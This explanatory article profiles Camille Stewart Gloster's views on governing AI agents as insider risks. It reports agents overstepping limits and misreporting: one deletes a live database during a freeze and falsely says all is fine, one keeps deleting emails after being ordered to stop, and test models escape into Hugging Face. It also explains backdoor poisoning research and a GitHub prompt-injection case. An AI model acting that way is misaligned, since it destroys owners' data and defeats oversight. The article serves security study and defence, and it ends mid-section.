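# Camille Stewart Gloster's public remarks on securing AI systems

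## Who Camille Stewart Gloster is and where she has spoken about AI security

Camille Stewart Gloster is a US lawyer and security strategist. From 2022 to 2024 she was the White House's first Deputy National Cyber Director for Technology and Ecosystem Security. She now runs CAS Strategies, a firm that advises on AI, cybersecurity and digital trust. Much of her recent public work, including a book that Wiley published in September 2026, is about how an organisation keeps control of AI systems once they can read its files, log in to its software and act on its behalf.

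Camille Stewart Gloster set out her position at length in Data Security Decoded's podcast interview *The Real Risks of Agentic AI in the Enterprise* (February 2026). She argued that organisations should think of AI agents "not as normal software, but as identities or employees" that make decisions and move around inside the company, and should control their access accordingly. She wants AI to support human security analysts, not replace them, and said a company has to "do AI ethics well to do AI security well".

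### The basic terms

A dental practice that gets forty emails a day from patients might use a program that reads each email and drafts a reply for the receptionist, who decides what to send. That program is an AI system. It consists of a model, which has learned patterns from large amounts of text, and ordinary software that feeds the model the emails and displays its drafts.

Now suppose the practice lets the program open the calendar, move the appointment, text the patient and charge a late-cancellation fee. It is now an AI agent, an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools with little human direction. The publisher's description of Stewart Gloster's *The Insider You Built* (2026) lists similar tasks for agents in larger organisations: scheduling meetings, generating reports, approving transactions and dealing with customers. These abilities change the security problem.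 Unlike a bad draft, which the receptionist can delete, a bad charge has already reached the patient's card. Anyone who can trick the program with a cleverly worded email may now also be able to reach the calendar and the payment system through it.

The AI supply chain is the data, models, software, hardware and outside services used to build and run an AI system. The dentist bought one product from one vendor, but that product also depends on the company that trained the model, the many sources of text the model learned from, the cloud provider whose chips run it, and perhaps a small firm whose connector links the product to the calendar. The dentist has probably never heard of most of these, yet a fault in any of them could expose patient records.

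"Secure by design" is the principle that a manufacturer builds security into a product from the start rather than leaving it to customers. Stewart Gloster explained the idea in SpyCast's *Cybersecurity in The White House* (2024), an interview for the International Spy Museum's podcast. She said the 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy aimed to use market forces to move companies away from racing to be first to market and towards considering security up front. She said it also aimed to shift the burden of security from individuals and small businesses to large companies and the federal government. For example, a cloud provider should supply security features so that a small business has to do much less of the work. If the dental practice's assistant were secure by design, the vendor would ship it with access only to the calendar, a second login step switched on, and a log of every change.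 She paired the phrase with "secure by default", which means that the protections are already on when the customer first opens the product.

### From law school to the White House

She was interested in the design stage before she worked on AI. She finished law school at American University in 2011 and joined Cyveillance, a cybersecurity firm in Northern Virginia. She told SpyCast that lawyers in the field then mostly handled breach notifications and contracts, and that she spent her early career persuading people that a lawyer belonged on the security team, helping to shape products from the beginning.

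American University's *Pursuing Purpose*, a profile from her time in office, dates the posts that followed:

- **2015:** the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), as a senior policy adviser on cyber, infrastructure and resilience.
- **2018:** Deloitte, as a cyber risk manager. Alongside that job she led a research project on how sensitive technology leaks out through the courts, which became the basis of training for federal bankruptcy judges.
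- **2019:** Google, as head of security policy and election integrity for Google Play and Android.
- **2021:** promotion to Google's global head of product security strategy. According to her own website, *Camille Stewart Gloster*, she set security and privacy priorities across the business units of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

The Google Play job in particular seems to have shaped what she now recommends. The work was closely related to "trust and safety", the discipline large platforms developed to police content and behaviour. In the Data Security Decoded interview, she argued that every organisation deploying AI now needs trust and safety as part of its security work, because an AI system's outputs and actions can do damage even if no one breaks in.

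Stewart Gloster was appointed in July 2022 to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which Congress had created the year before. The director is the president's principal adviser on cyber matters, and the office coordinates the federal departments' work on them. Stewart Gloster told SpyCast that the director had four deputies, including one for federal networks, one for strategy and budgets, and one for cyber operations. She was the deputy for what she called future resilience, which covered emerging technologies such as AI and quantum computing, supply chain security, privacy, human rights in technology, and the cyber workforce.

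That job involved less AI than a reader of her later profiles might think. In the White House's *Office of the National Cyber Director Announces Camille Stewart Gloster* (2022), the director, Chris Inglis, listed priorities she would help advance, including resilient software and hardware supply chains, a more diverse cyber workforce and cyber education. The announcement does not mention AI. The document she most clearly led was the 2023 National Cyber Workforce and Education Strategy, and she calls herself its primary architect.

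According to her biography as a fellow at New York University, the Reiss Center on Law and Security's *Camille Stewart Gloster*, she sat on the White House AI Council, led the Open Source Software Security Initiative and played "an integral part" in drafting and implementing President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The evidence for that last claim comes from biographies, which don't identify the provisions she worked on, so the order shouldn't be read as a statement of her personal views.

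### What she sells

Since leaving government, Stewart Gloster has earned her living in the field she comments on. Her profile on Intro, a marketplace for paid expert calls, lists a former job as senior director for AI and resilience services at the security company CrowdStrike, where she built the AI security services programme and co-wrote the enterprise AI strategy. The profile gives no dates for the job. It also lists her as chief AI strategist for the Data & Trust Alliance, work she does through CAS Strategies.

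On the same profile, she offers a 15-minute video call for $250 and a monthly subscription for $1,350, with AI governance among the subjects. She also serves some clients as a "fractional" (part-time) chief AI officer or chief information security officer.

When Stewart Gloster tells companies to invest in AI governance, she is recommending a service she provides. Her advice still deserves consideration, because people who do this work for a living see failures that outsiders don't, but her commercial interest is a reason to ask which parts would hold up if someone else had given them. Some of her recommendations would bring a consultant little business. In the February 2026 interview, she urged companies to turn on multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, and told them that AI is not the best tool for every process. Claims that create demand for a new kind of programme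 deserve more scrutiny, especially those about the ACE Framework, her own model for investigating failures of AI agents.

Rubrik, which sells a platform for governing agents, sponsors Data Security Decoded, and the host paused the interview to promote the platform's feature for reversing an agent's mistakes. Stewart Gloster agreed that the ability to undo a mistake is "huge", but she spoke about the capability in general and did not endorse the product.

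### The public record

She said very little about AI in her known remarks from her time in office, and accounts of two of her appearances don't mention it. In December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, she spoke at a forum of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). DFRLab's *The White House's new deputy cyber director* (2022) reports that she discussed the emerging-technology supply chain, quantum computing, blockchain-based services and unfilled cybersecurity jobs. The following February, she told a CyberScoop event that the coming national strategy would try to "rearchitect our digital ecosystem", according to FedScoop's *Camille Stewart Gloster*.

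The office's public position on the subject came from her superior, Kemba Walden, then acting director. In June 2023 Walden told an Amazon Web Services conference that the national cyber strategy could help contain the dangers of generative AI. Nextgov's *White House cyber strategy can help mitigate AI dangers, official says* (2023) reported her argument that the strategy's provisions on data privacy and security would help because these models learn from data. Potomac Officers Club's *ONCD's Kemba Walden Says National Cyber Strategy Could Curb Generative AI Risks* adds that she pointed to secure by design. Both ideas appear later in Stewart Gloster's own advice.

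The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, complained in *Enumerate Plans to Use AI to Improve Cyber Resilience* (2023) that the strategy was "virtually silent" on how AI would affect cybersecurity, and asked the White House for an addendum. Stewart Gloster in effect answered this criticism in the SpyCast interview, though she didn't mention the think tank. She said that rules written for one current product become outdated, so policymakers should start from what they want to protect, and that the strategy was technology-agnostic for this reason. This is a fairly good defence against the charge of neglecting AI's risks. It is a weaker response to the foundation's request for a plan to use AI in defence, because a goal that applies to any technology doesn't tell an agency what to do with a particular one.

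She spoke more freely about AI after leaving office, at first in relation to skills. New America's *Recapping the National Cybersecurity Strategy One Year Out* (2024) summarises a public conversation with a Politico reporter in which she said that AI had changed the work of security professionals but not the nature of the workforce strategy. She also described generative AI as a high priority for ONCD, which suggests that the office was doing more on the subject than she mentioned in her speeches there. Two months later, on SpyCast, she called AI "a tool, not a solution" and warned people against using it to produce work they lacked the background to check.

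Stewart Gloster's first recorded remarks on AI agents date from February 2025. Foley (2025), the law firm that hosted the talk, reported that she discussed chatbots such as ChatGPT and then agents that perform more complex tasks. She favoured automating routine work but stressed the need for human expertise. By the February 2026 podcast, agents had become a main subject, and her concern had shifted from what users understand to what the software can access. She has insisted on human judgement throughout her remarks.

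| Date | Form | Occasion | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Talk, in office | Forum covered by DFRLab | Emerging technology, workforce |
| February 2023 | Remark, in office | CyberScoop event, quoted by FedScoop | National Cybersecurity Strategy |
| May 2024 (published) | Public interview | Recap by New America | The strategy after one year |
| July 2024 | Podcast | SpyCast | ONCD, cyber skills, regulation |
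| February 2025 | Talk | Staff event at Foley | Generative AI at work |
| February 2026 | Podcast | Data Security Decoded | Agents, identity and access |
| September 2026 | Book | Stewart Gloster, published by Wiley | Governing AI agents |

Stewart Gloster also writes a newsletter, "Command Line with Camille", and has responded publicly to the federal government's 2025 AI Action Plan.

Some of these sources are better evidence of what she thinks than others. The two podcasts from 2024 and 2026 have transcripts, so a reader can check her wording and see the question that prompted it. New America and Foley published short summaries of events with a guest they admired, and their paraphrases may have softened or left out her caveats. None of the interviews is adversarial. Caleb Tolin, the host of Data Security Decoded, agreed with nearly everything she said, so the transcript shows her position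 clearly, but he hardly tested it.

The longest item is Stewart Gloster's book, *The Insider You Built: How Organizations Stay in Control of Autonomous AI Agents*, which Wiley published in paperback on 15 September 2026. One Taiwanese shop lists it with the subtitle "Accountability and Governance of Autonomous AI Agents", although the Chinese description on the same page translates the usual subtitle. A trade listing based on Wiley's data from May 2026 gives the length as 224 pages, while the Taiwanese shop, which had a copy in stock, gives 352. The lower number is probably an estimate from before publication. In October 2026 she discussed the book with Nicol Turner Lee on the TechTank podcast, in Brookings' *Addressing 'insider' AI agents with Camille Stewart Gloster*.

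## Checking models and data and designing in security before deployment

Stewart Gloster's 2025 newsletter article "AI Deployment Playbook" lists four issues for an organisation to settle before it deploys AI or expands its use: data, governance, security and workforce planning. For the dental practice, data would mean deciding which patient records the assistant may read, and governance would mean deciding who approves the purchase and who is responsible for a wrong charge. Security would cover the assistant's logins and permissions. Workforce planning would cover what the receptionist does once a program drafts the emails, and whether anyone can still manage the calendar by hand.

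According to Data Security Decoded's summary of her February 2026 interview, she treats conditional access as a foundation for AI deployment. The term means login rules that take circumstances into account, so a correct password entered on an unknown laptop at 3 a.m. may not be enough. She also raised the problem of "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use without their employer's approval.

In All Tech Is Human's *Camille Stewart Gloster profile interview*, she said that companies skip this work because the market rewards them for speed, scale and market share, not for building in safety and security from the start. As a result, companies often adopt responsible practices only after someone has been harmed. This explanation seems right as far as it goes, because a company that pays for checks before launch has little to show for the money if they work.

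Governments were making the same case for early security in 2023. That June, Lindy Cameron, then head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned against retrofitting security into AI systems years later, and the centre later announced international guidelines for developing AI securely. At the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, Lai and Spring, in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, applied secure by design to AI and held the manufacturer responsible from the first idea to the product's end of life. Their advice is for the companies that build AI, while the playbook is for the organisations that deploy it, most of which had no part in designing the model.

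Stewart Gloster led supply chain and data security work at ONCD, according to Just Security's *Camille Stewart*, but she doesn't explain in her known remarks how to check an AI model or the data behind it. Detailed advice on those steps comes from government agencies and engineers.

### Listing the parts

The Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (2026) at Oxford warns that one weak supplier, especially one that nobody has noticed, can undermine the security of a whole AI supply chain. A deployer therefore first needs to find out who and what is in the chain. For the dental practice, that means recording the suppliers, the model version and any outside software the calendar connector uses. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) advises organisations to assess these components throughout the product's life, as part of their ordinary cyber risk management. It warns that an attack through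 a single component could expose training data, degrade the system or run malicious code.

An organisation that has not listed its components will probably discover the gap when somebody else has a breach. In 2025 attackers compromised a handful of popular packages in a public registry where developers share reusable code. The attack, known as Shai-Hulud, reached thousands of other projects through routine updates, according to Wired-Gov's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem* (2026). A company could quickly search a list of its components for the affected packages, but without a list it would have to start by ringing its vendors. Shadow AI makes this worse because a list compiled from purchase records will miss any tool that an employee signed up for with a personal email address.

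### Establishing provenance

Provenance is the documented origin and history of data or of a model. Part of it is fairly easy to check, because a publisher can digitally sign a file and the buyer's software can then confirm that nobody has altered it since. One contributor to AI Cyber Magazine (2026) calls such checks mandatory for the connectors that give an agent its tools, because an attacker could otherwise slip in a malicious connector.

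Establishing what went into the model is much harder. A developer can sign a model in good faith without knowing that someone planted material in its training data. Attackers use this technique, called data poisoning, sometimes to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger phrase.

In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that a poisoner controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. This made large models seem harder to poison, because an attacker would need an enormous amount of material to make up 0.1% of their training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would work instead.

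The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, a token being a word or part of one. Some of the smaller models trained on half or double that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

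To measure the effect, the researchers gave the models 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the output, a measure of how unpredictable text is. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably garbled. With 250 documents, the rise passed 200 by the end of training at every model size, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was 0.00016%, or about one token in 620,000. Souly and colleagues give the percentages for the smallest and largest models, and the other figures in this table come from the same calculation.

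| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share in 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

In the experiment, 250 planted documents of this length were enough to attack the 13-billion-parameter model, whereas the old assumption implied that an attacker would need about 155,000.

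This result has several limitations. Producing gibberish is a nuisance, but it doesn't leak anyone's records. The researchers measured the effect in raw models, before the further training that turns them into assistants. The largest commercial models also have far more than 13 billion parameters. Finally, the researchers put the documents into the training data themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how hard it would be to get 250 documents past a developer's filters.

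Souly and colleagues also tried other backdoors. They continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. That backdoor slowly weakened with further training on clean data, at a rate that varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples. They had only three cases to compare and drew no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

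Another of their tests, which matters more to an ordinary company, covered fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a finished model to a purpose. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and the absolute number of poisoned examples was again the main factor. Developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, although the researchers note that it is less well studied how practical this would be.

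The experiment is good evidence that a large volume of clean data doesn't by itself protect a model, though it doesn't show that any product on sale contains such a backdoor. It supports settling questions about data first, particularly for an organisation that fine-tunes its own model. Such an organisation should be able to say who supplied each batch of examples. Otherwise, if the model starts to misbehave, the organisation won't know which batch to remove.

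### What a buyer can find out

The practical objection to advice about provenance is that most organisations don't train or fine-tune models. The dental practice will never see the model's training data. The developer may regard the data as a trade secret, and the vendor that sold the assistant may know little more than the dentist does. Even full access would be of limited use, because the buyer would have to find 250 documents among 260 billion tokens without knowing the trigger.

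An "AI bill of materials" is a partial answer. It comes with the product and lists the models, datasets, software and services inside, like the ingredients on a food label. The dental practice could use the list to find out quickly whether a newly discovered fault affects it, and the list would have helped in this way with an attack like Shai-Hulud.

The bill of materials is much less useful against poisoning. An entry for "public web text" could be accurate even if that text included 250 planted documents. The buyer also has to trust the supplier to compile the list honestly and keep it up to date, since a vendor that hosts the model can replace the model overnight. A small customer can ask for a bill of materials but has little power to insist on one. Whether governments should require suppliers to be more open is a separate policy question.

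Buyers can ask for evidence about the product's behaviour instead. AI Cyber Magazine asked ten technology and security leaders what a customer should demand from a vendor before deploying an autonomous agent. Dan Barahona, co-founder of the training provider APIsec University, wanted repeatable security tests, with logs, showing that an attacker can't talk the agent into breaking its rules. Mudita Khurana, a security engineer, wanted a record that includes actions the agent considered but did not take. In their published answers, none of the ten asked where the training data came from. That may be because the magazine asked about keeping agents within bounds, but it also fits the buyer's position, since a customer can't check a training set the way they can check a log.

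### Testing the model and the system around it

Tests before launch are good at finding faults that an ordinary user might stumble on, but poor at finding backdoors. The models that Souly and colleagues trained to switch to German after a trigger phrase behaved normally without it. They also ignored similar phrases, so a tester who guessed almost the right words would have seen nothing wrong. A clean test result therefore can't replace knowing where a model came from.

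The test should also cover the data and tools connected to the model. A security executive writing in AI Cyber Magazine argues that a model in isolation can make things up without hurting anyone, and that the risk begins when somebody connects it to sensitive data and tools. For the dental practice, a useful test would be to send the assistant an email containing hidden instructions to cancel another patient's appointment, then check whether the appointment is still on the calendar. The vendor or the practice would need to repeat the test whenever the model changed.

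When a company doesn't test an AI system before deployment, its customers are left to discover the mistakes. Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about refunds. The passenger took the airline to court, and the airline was held responsible for the chatbot's answer. Checking the chatbot's answers against the airline's refund policy could have caught the mistake before anyone relied on it.

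### Limiting what the system can reach

Provenance checks and testing don't catch every hidden fault, so the deployer has to limit the damage the remaining ones could do. Stewart Gloster wants companies to control an agent's access as they would an employee's. The security term is least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the access its task requires. Sumeet Jeswani, a cloud security specialist at Google, told AI Cyber Magazine that developers commonly make the mistake of giving an agent an administrator's key when it only needs to read part of a database.

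The software developer Simon Willison gives designers a more specific warning about what he calls the "lethal trifecta". An agent becomes dangerous when it reads content from strangers, can see private data and can send messages to the outside world. In May 2025, an agent met all three conditions on GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. It used GitHub's official connector to read a public post containing instructions addressed to AI agents. It followed them, collected information from private projects and published it in a public one. The instructions would have had much less effect if the agent had been unable to access private projects while reading public posts.

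The dental assistant has the same dangerous combination, because it reads emails from anyone, opens patient records and sends texts. A more careful designer would show it only free calendar slots and let it send only a standard confirmation to the number already on file.

Ordinary software should enforce limits like these. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls them hard boundaries, in contrast to the soft boundary of training a model to behave, which may not work. Allie Howe, who argues for design reviews in AI Cyber Magazine, also counts human approval as a hard boundary, but warns that tired people approve things they shouldn't. Howe is building a product for such reviews, so has an interest in recommending them, but the basic remedy of removing access the agent doesn't need requires no new product.

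### Planning for failure

Limits on access would not help if the model suddenly produced gibberish. The dental practice would then need another way to book patients, which is one reason to plan staffing before launch, while the receptionist still works there.

Stewart Gloster's advice on this step is mostly about people. According to its publisher, her book gives guidance on coordinating the response across security, legal and leadership teams. An organisation can decide before deploying the agent who may switch it off, who tells the customers and who reverses its actions. To cover part of this, Abdul-Hakeem Ajijola, who chairs the African Union Cybersecurity Experts Group, recommends that buyers ask the vendor for proof that people can always see, stop and correct what the system does.

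Eva Benn, a security manager at Microsoft, told AI Cyber Magazine about an agent on a popular coding platform that deleted a company's live database. The agent did this during a freeze on changes and without permission to touch the live system, then falsely assured the people in charge that everything was fine. A backup that the agent couldn't delete would have limited the loss. The company also needed activity logs that the agent couldn't alter, because the agent's own account was false.

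## Governing AI agents and investigating their failures

Insider risk is the risk of harm from a person or system with legitimate access. A bookkeeper who pays a fake supplier and a careless employee who emails the payroll file to the wrong person are both insider risks. Stewart Gloster puts AI agents in the same category because they have delegated authority, which is permission to act on behalf of a person or organisation. For example, an agent with permission to approve payments could lose the company money without breaking into its systems.

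### How an agent becomes an insider risk

On Data Security Decoded, she said that emergent behaviour (behaviour nobody designed or expected), badly written rules or bad data could turn an agent into "what amounts to an insider risk". None of these requires an attacker. She also pointed out that an AI system collects information from many parts of a company, so an attacker who gets into a poorly protected one has less need to search the rest of the network.

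She also said she often sees companies give people access to a system and forget to remove it. This usually does little harm, because those people have no reason to go back. An agent lacks that context and may well use the old permission. If the dental practice's assistant runs on the receptionist's account, it can open everything that account can, including files the receptionist hasn't looked at in years.

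When a trade magazine asked 17 experts to predict the AI security surprises of 2026, one predicted that the biggest failures would come from authorised agents combining data and permissions in unforeseen ways, and summed up this kind of failure as "No exploits. Clean logs. Real harm." A "clean" log in this sense may record every harmful action, but software that searches for attacks will miss them because none of the entries looks like an attack.

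According to the publisher's description of Stewart Gloster's book, 79% of executives say their organisations have deployed AI agents, while few companies have frameworks for governing them. The description doesn't identify the survey, the sample or the question behind the figure. An agent that drafts meeting notes and one that transfers money might both count as "deployed", so the figure is weak evidence of how many companies face the problem she describes.

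### Whether existing security practice is enough

In their article for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Lai and Spring argue that AI is a type of software, and that its makers should start with the security practices they would apply to any other software. They reason that an attacker who wants to change a model's output can craft a deceptive input, but can also break into the ordinary software around the model, which attackers already know how to do. Protections specific to AI therefore matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure. Lai and Spring accept that some practices, such as data management, need adapting and that some problems unique to AI will remain.

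The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, takes a similar position on agents. It advises companies that deploy them to use established controls, including isolated environments, least privilege, monitoring and audit logs. It assigns developers the ongoing work on newer problems, such as prompt injection (instructions hidden in the content an agent reads) and false information planted in an agent's memory.

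Instacart's security chief, Mrityunjay Gautam, disagrees. He argues that agents may be software but "can't be secured like it", and that companies should treat them as "thinking entities" (Rasmussen, 2026, *AI agents are the new insider threat*). Okta, which published the piece, sells identity management software, so it benefits if customers agree. *Meta’s AI Safety Chief Couldn’t Stop Her Own Agent* (Security Boulevard, 2026) argues more specifically that companies designed their access controls for identities that behave predictably within a fixed scope, and their audit logs for separate actions that someone can trace to a source. An agent chooses its own steps, and may choose different ones when it gets the same request again.

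Stewart Gloster's position is closer to CISA's than her language suggests. She tells companies not to treat agents as normal software, yet her first recommendation against agent risks is multi-factor authentication, which she says fewer than half of organisations have implemented. She also recommends "zero trust", which means checking each request, even from inside the network. Lai and Spring describe AI as software that generates predictions, recommendations or decisions, and don't discuss agents that carry out those decisions.

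The US government has not settled how to govern AI agents either. By February 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had launched an initiative on standards for agents and requested information on securing them, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI in Focus Opportunities Risks and Governance* (2026).

### An invented example: 200 wrong payments

A hypothetical case shows where the older controls work and where they fall short. A building company has an accounts agent that may approve supplier payments of up to $5,000 each. Some suppliers send reminders, each with a new reference number, for bills the company has just paid. The agent treats the reminders as new invoices and pays 200 bills a second time. If every payment is $5,000, the company loses $1 million, even though each payment is within the limit.

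Least privilege still helps here, because it keeps the agent out of the payroll and prevents it from approving a $50,000 payment. But the agent needs permission to pay suppliers, and paying suppliers is all it did. The building company limited the size of each payment but forgot to limit the total. The *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which works on digital identity standards, describes how a system can stay within its authorised scope and still cause a bad outcome if people defined that scope poorly.

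The obvious fix is a daily cap of, say, $50,000. How much it saves depends on how fast the agent makes the payments. The table is based on the assumptions that every payment is $5,000, that somebody investigates when the cap blocks a payment, and that a person reviewing the payments at the end of each five-day week would recognise the duplicates.

| Control added to the $5,000 limit | Loss if all 200 payments come in one day | Loss at 10 payments a day for 20 working days |
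|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | $1 million |
| $50,000 daily cap | $50,000 | $1 million |
| Weekly review by a person | $1 million | $250,000 |
| Daily cap and weekly review | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Match each payment to an unpaid order | $0 | $0 |

The most effective control in the table is an old accounting check, in which ordinary software compares each invoice with the purchase order and the company's payment records before paying it. The orders behind the 200 reminders would show as paid in full, so the software would reject the first duplicate. The check would fail if the agent could also create purchase orders, so somebody else should create them.

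The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* holds that software must check a permission at the moment of the action, because the conditions that justified it may have changed since somebody granted it. Those conditions include the activity of other agents with the same instructions. If the building company ran five copies of its agent, each with its own $50,000 daily cap, together they could pay out $250,000 a day, so a single cap has to cover all the copies.

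### Identity management

The building company should give each agent its own account. Staff could then see which agent made a payment and switch that agent off without locking out anyone else. This is a large job in a big organisation. On the podcast, Stewart Gloster cited an industry report's figure of roughly 82 non-human identities for every human one. Non-human identities include agents, connected devices and links between programs.

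She also warned about OAuth, which lets a person open several applications with one login. After the login, the system issues a token, a kind of digital pass. Someone who steals the token can move between applications even though the real user passed multi-factor authentication. She therefore advises companies not to let people reach their most sensitive applications through a general login such as an email account.

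Her most concrete example came from an organisation she had spoken to that week, where any access an agent grants expires after 24 hours. The agent can recommend a longer period, but a person has to approve it. This is a simple way to deal with forgotten permissions, because the access ends even if everyone forgets about it. It would not have helped the building company, whose money would be gone long before the access expired.

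A valid identity shows who made a payment but doesn't establish whether the payment was right. If the agent logs in with a manager's credentials, the record doesn't even show which of them approved it. According to an individual's draft proposal to the IETF, which develops internet standards, today's protocols can't establish which agent performed an action, whether it had the authority to do so, or whether an outsider can verify the evidence. The draft has no standing as a standard.

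### What an investigator needs from the logs

The building company's log might show that the agent approved payment 4471, for $4,980, at 10:32. Staff could use that entry to find the duplicates, but not to work out why they occurred. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, distinguishes a workflow log, which records what happened, from an audit trail, which also records who acted, with what authority, and when that authority expired.

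*Auditable Agents* sets out five requirements for a defensible audit. Roughly, an auditor must be able to reconstruct the agent's actions, cover its whole life cycle, check its conduct against policy, attribute responsibility, and trust that nobody has tampered with the evidence. The third requirement is awkward for the building company, because all 200 payments comply with the policy as written. An investigator would have to look further, and would want to know:

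- which reminders the agent read, and which instructions and version of the model it was using at the time
- who chose the $5,000 limit, and whether that person considered a limit on the total
- whether anyone had told the agent to clear the backlog quickly
- whether the reminders really came from the suppliers
- whether a member of staff saw a warning and dismissed it

The right fix depends on what caused the failure. If the agent misread a clear document, the company needs better tests or a different model. If a manager told it to skip the usual checks, a new model won't help. If someone forged the reminders, the company should report the fraud to the police. Attribution, establishing which person, system or decision caused an action, is therefore useful even to a company that doesn't want to blame anyone.

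Stewart Gloster wants companies to collect a lot of data about how their systems operate and use it for detection that adapts as conditions change. She recommends monitoring for unexpected movements by agents, in addition to the usual search for anomalies. At the building company, such a monitor might detect that payments to one supplier had doubled. But if the duplicate payments arrived at a steady ten a day, an adaptive monitor could come to classify them as normal. The fixed check against purchase orders doesn't have this problem, so her preference for adaptive over static rules is better advice for spotting unfamiliar behaviour than for enforcing a known limit.

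### Stopping the agent and repairing the damage

An incident response plan tells staff how to stop an incident, find the cause and restore what they can. These steps still apply to AI agents, but stopping an agent can fail in a new way, because it may ignore the order. Security Boulevard describes how an agent belonging to Yue, Meta's AI safety chief, lost a safety instruction and began deleting her emails. It carried on when she ordered it to stop, and the deletions sped up when she repeated the order. She had to run to her computer and shut down the processes by hand, and by then the agent had deleted hundreds of emails.

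A company should be able to shut off an agent without the agent's cooperation. At the building company, someone in accounts should be able to cut the agent's connection to the bank without sending it a message. Yue's agent later acknowledged that it had violated her instruction and promised to add a permanent rule to its memory. This is a weak fix because the rule it broke was also an instruction, which the agent had lost.

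Restoring the earlier state can be harder still. Stewart Gloster said on the podcast that rewinding an agent's action isn't always enough, and that a company must also make sure it can recreate the data. Backups can't recover money that has been paid out. The building company would have to ask its suppliers for refunds, and it would need the audit trail to show each of them which payment was the duplicate.

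### The ACE Framework

Stewart Gloster's own contribution to investigating such failures is the ACE Framework. The advance listing for her book, based on Wiley's data from April 2026, and a listing in Taiwan both expand the name as "Agent-Centered Enforcement and Attribution." The bookseller Porchlight replaces "Agent-Centered" with "Authority-Centered." "Authority-Centered" arguably fits her argument better, because the danger she describes comes from the authority people give the agent.

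The publisher describes ACE as a practical model for investigating, attributing and responding to failures when AI systems act with delegated authority. It treats these failures as governance problems and looks for breakdowns "across human and machine decision paths". The book also covers oversight by boards and executives, and how to adapt an existing insider risk programme to agents. The description doesn't set out the framework's parts or steps, so it isn't enough to judge the method.

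The aim is sound. At the building company, the machine's path runs from the reminder to the payment, and the human path includes the manager who set the limit and whoever connected the agent to the mailbox. If investigators concluded only that "the AI made a mistake," the limit would stay as it was, and the next agent could lose another million.

Good investigators of ordinary accidents already look for causes beyond the last person who touched the controls. ACE would be worth adopting as a separate programme only if it helped with problems specific to agents, such as shared credentials or an instruction that is no longer in the agent's memory. The publisher promises "durable governance infrastructure that evolves alongside AI capabilities", but the description contains no evidence that investigators who use the framework reach better answers than those who don't.

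### How far the insider comparison holds

Others besides Stewart Gloster have called agents insiders. In January, a month before her podcast interview, Today's General Counsel's *AI Agents Are an Emerging Insider Risk Companies Can’t Ignore* (2026) reported that Wendi Whitmore of the security company Palo Alto Networks considered agents a significant insider threat. In March, Krebs on Security (2026) wrote that agents were blurring the line between "trusted co-worker and insider threat". This agreement shows that practitioners find the comparison useful, but many who make it also sell security products or advice.

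Comparing an AI agent to a new employee encourages a company to ask sensible questions about access, such as what the agent can reach, who supervises it and when its permissions end. The comparison is less useful for motive. DTEX, which sells insider risk software, points out that agents form no grievance or intent. Companies that monitor staff for resentment or financial trouble therefore have no comparable signs to look for in an agent.

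Agents also have no employment duties and no personal liability. A bookkeeper who knows that a false payment could get her fired or taken to court has a reason to stop and ask. A company can't discipline an agent or shift the blame to it. In the refund case, Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a British Columbia tribunal rejected the argument in 2024, as Okta recounts. Calling an agent an "employee" is therefore harmless as a guide for setting permissions, but misleading if it suggests that the agent can be responsible for what it does.

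In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cahoon and Sparacino (2026), in *AI Governance*, report Professor David Hoffman's argument that this was a failure of governance and not a case of "rogue AI". Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* calls it an example of the "AI insider", noting that no outside adversary was involved and that the safeguards had been "deliberately relaxed" for the test. People chose to relax those safeguards, which supports Hoffman's view. The insider label fits less well, because the models had OpenAI's permission to run but no permission from Hugging Face.

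## What she asks of government and of industry

In her December 2022 talk, which DFRLab covered, Stewart Gloster called cybersecurity "a shared problem" for the public and private sectors. The 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy said that, in principle, the organisations best able to bear the burden of fixing it should do so. In *The Biden-Harris Administration’s National Cybersecurity Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the strategy's drafters said they had to consider political economy as well as national security.

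### Whether she applied the 2023 strategy to AI

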